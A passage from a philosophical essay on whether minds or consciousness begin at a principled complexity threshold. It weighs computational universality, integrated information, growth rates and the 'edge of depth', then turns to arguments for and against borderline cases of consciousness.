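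The physicist Stephen Wolfram believes that the natural cutoff is very low and that nearly everything interesting is above it. His book *A New Kind of Science* calls this idea, the Principle of Computational Equivalence, "a bold hypothesis". According to the Wolfram Institute's *Computational Foundations for the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, the principle states that above "some low threshold" systems are always equivalent in the sophistication of their computations. Wolfram Science explains that there is essentially one highest level of sophistication, and almost all processes that aren't obviously simple reach it.

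Much of the support for Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence comes from small cellular automata such as Rule 30. If the principle is true, even a brain can't in general predict such a system with less computation than the system itself performs. Nobody has proved the principle. In a note on human thinking, Wolfram says we will presumably get complete evidence that it applies to people only gradually, as computers imitate more of what people do.

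Wolfram thinks the threshold is too low to serve as a cutoff for minds. In *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, Wolfram (2017) says that there is "no bright line" between what brains do and the "merely computational", and that the motion of the weather is as sophisticated as a brain. In *Intelligence in the Universe*, he argues that if intelligence means the ability to do sophisticated computation, we should see it "all over the place". He holds that our brains are special because of the detailed history that shaped them and their memories.

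Bennett gives an even stranger example, a single particle bouncing around in a box with walls of a suitable shape. Physicists have shown that its motion is universal. We could choose a starting position from which the particle enters a certain region if and only if White has a winning strategy in chess. Another starting position would lead it there if and only if the millionth decimal digit of pi is 7. Anyone who thinks universality is sufficient for a mind has to accept that the particle has one.

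He objected to universality as a measure of organisation because it depends on the laws a system follows and not on the system's current state. It therefore doesn't distinguish a system that could behave in complex ways from one that has already done so. The same problem arises when universality is used as a threshold for minds, because a universal machine with a blank tape is as universal as one whose tape holds a program for a human mind.

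Universality doesn't seem necessary for a mind either. A strictly universal machine needs unlimited memory, which no brain has. Wolfram himself, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, describes what brains and neural networks do as "distinctly weaker" than general computation. An adult can hold perhaps five to seven items in working memory, and he thinks this is one reason we generally can't run code in our heads. Brains are good at the narrower task of reducing large amounts of sensory data to a few decisions by finding shortcuts where they exist.

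In the same essay he also looks for sizes at which new abilities appear. Neural networks seem to have gained a series of new abilities as they grew. Human brains, with around 100 billion neurons, can use language that combines words into new meanings, and a cat's brain, with about 100 million by his figure, apparently can't. Even if language becomes possible at a definite size, that size doesn't mark where minds begin, since hardly anyone thinks that cats have no minds.

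### Zero integrated information

Integrated information theory has the simplest cutoff, between a score (φₛ) of zero and any score above it. This cutoff needs no universal machine or chosen number. It also marks a real difference, because only a system with a φₛ of zero can be divided somewhere without any loss.

The difference between a zero and a positive score can be as small as we like, however. Under the 2025 revision of the formula, a loop of perfectly reliable gates has a φₛ of zero, but the same loop has a tiny positive φₛ if each gate fails once in a trillion steps. This difference is real, but it would be surprising if the presence of experience depended on it. An earlier version of the formula gave the reliable loop a high score, which adds to the doubt.

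The theory has a second sharp line, because only the best-integrated of several overlapping systems is conscious. Albantakis and colleagues' pair of units scores 0.17. If we slowly strengthened its connections to the third unit, so that the trio's score rose from 0.169 to 0.171 while the pair's own score stayed the same, the pair would stop being conscious, although almost nothing had happened to it. Defenders of the theory accept such consequences. They hold that experience has definite borders and therefore expect a sudden switch, so the line isn't arbitrary within the theory. But we have no independent sign that experience begins or ends at these points.

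### Growth rates and the edge of depth

The division between polynomial and exponential growth is principled too, as far as computation is concerned, since it doesn't depend on which ordinary computer we use. But some growth rates fall between the two. A running time of n raised to the power log₂ n eventually outgrows every polynomial, yet it grows much more slowly than an exponential. For a conversation of 100 sentences, it comes to about 2 × 10¹³ steps. So anyone who uses growth rate to separate minds from lookup tables must choose whether to draw the line where polynomial growth ends or where exponential growth begins.

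Nothing about minds gives us a reason to choose one cutoff over another. The objection to a lookup table was that it does no thinking, and its exponential size is a symptom of that. A method whose resource needs grow faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential might still do a great deal of thinking, though inefficiently.

The last candidate is the limit on effective complexity that Ay and colleagues compare to a phase transition. They call it the "edge of depth", because nearly every string above it has an astronomical depth. The jump in depth is mathematically proven, so the edge is not a convention, but it is useless as a cutoff for minds because brains, rocks and computers are all below it. Its position is also imprecise for anything of physical size, because it includes constants that depend on the universal machine. Ay and colleagues point out that the constants matter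 less as strings get longer, but the edge rises only with the logarithm of the length. If the constants total 1,000 bits, the part that depends on length would outweigh them only for strings longer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ bits, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Universality, a positive φₛ, polynomial growth and the edge of depth are all better places for a line than an arbitrary number of bits, because each has a definition that explains why the line falls there. But in every case we lack a reason to think that a mind begins at the same place. We need one because a boundary can be real without marking the distinction we care about, just as the freezing point of water is a real boundary that nobody would use to separate living things from dead ones.

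### Whether consciousness can have borderline cases

Someone who accepts the small-steps argument still has to say what happens in the middle of the series. For heaps, the answer is that some piles of sand are neither definitely heaps nor definitely not, and once the grains are fully described, there is nothing more to find out. The same answer seems fine for minds in the sense of intelligent agents. A thermostat, an ant and a dog respond to their surroundings with increasing flexibility, and it would not be puzzling if "agent" were as vague as "heap".

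Several philosophers deny that consciousness can have borderline cases. A dull ache may grow very faint as you fall asleep, but even a faint ache is felt. There seems to be no state between feeling something and feeling nothing.

Michael Antony argued in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006) that if our concept of a conscious state has no borderline cases, and is correct in that respect, then common theories that identify consciousness with a complex physical or functional property are false, because such properties do have borderline cases. The same would be true of a theory that used a threshold such as "about 10¹⁰ bits on an ordinary machine", since even slight vagueness allows borderline cases. In a 2008 article he argued that the concept is sharp, because we can't meet the conditions for conceiving of a borderline case.

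In *Vagueness and Zombies* (2017), Jonathan Simon reaches a similar conclusion by another route: there are no borderline cases of experience. He starts from the claim that any borderline case has a description that shows a competent speaker why it is borderline. For baldness, the description would give the number and position of a man's hairs. Simon then appeals to zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to us but without experience. If zombies are conceivable, no physical description, however complete, settles whether a being has experience, so none could show that a case is borderline.

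The argument is weakest where it relies on zombies. Many philosophers think zombies seem conceivable only because we don't yet understand how brains produce experience. They can explain the difficulty of describing borderline consciousness the same way.

In *Borderline Consciousness* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that some systems are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. In his view, the only alternatives are that nothing is conscious, that everything is, or that there is a sharp line between conscious and non-conscious systems. He rejects the first two as implausible. He rejects the sharp line because the animal kingdom, the development of a foetus and the process of waking up all seem to be continuous, with no natural place to put one.

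He also replies to people who can't imagine a borderline case. They usually try to imagine what it would be like to be in one. But if there is something it is like, the case isn't borderline, so the attempt was bound to fail, and its failure is no evidence of whether borderline cases exist.

This reply seems right, and it greatly weakens the appeal to imagination. His case against a sharp line is less secure. We don't know which process in the brain constitutes experience, and an atomic pile shows that a gradual change in ingredients can cause an abrupt change in behaviour. But abrupt changes in nature usually turn out to happen over a narrow range. A cluster of a few hundred water molecules has no exact freezing point, and the transition would be perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large sample. If consciousness depends on anything like a phase transition in a finite brain, we should expect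 a narrow range of borderline cases.

If Antony and Simon are right, a complexity threshold has to be exact, which leaves candidates such as a φₛ above zero and rules out K, depth and effective complexity. If Schwitzgebel is right, the threshold should be blurred, and the machine argument is much weaker. But blurring the threshold only helps a measure that already gets the clear cases right. K doesn't, because the litre of air is clearly not a mind, yet it scores far above any cutoff we might choose for a brain.

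Discussions of graded minds often confuse degrees with borderline cases, but a property can come in degrees without having borderline cases. Sounds vary in loudness, yet a quiet sound is still definitely a sound. Similarly, integrated information theory allows enormous differences in the amount of consciousness but no borderline cases. Yampolskiy speculates that consciousness might be continuous and rise with general intelligence, or with another property he calls "mindness". He also mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that there could be a fractional number of minds, such as 0.3 of one. The idea that minds come in degrees doesn't settle whether the scale begins at a sharp zero or fades out with no definite lower end.

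If minds fade out with no definite end, people will still need cutoffs, and the right one will depend on what they need it for. The 0.31 cutoff misses a few minimally conscious patients. A doctor deciding whether to give pain relief therefore has good reason to use a lower one, because an unnecessary painkiller does much less harm than untreated pain. A researcher who wants only participants who are certainly conscious might set the cutoff at the level of healthy, fully awake people.
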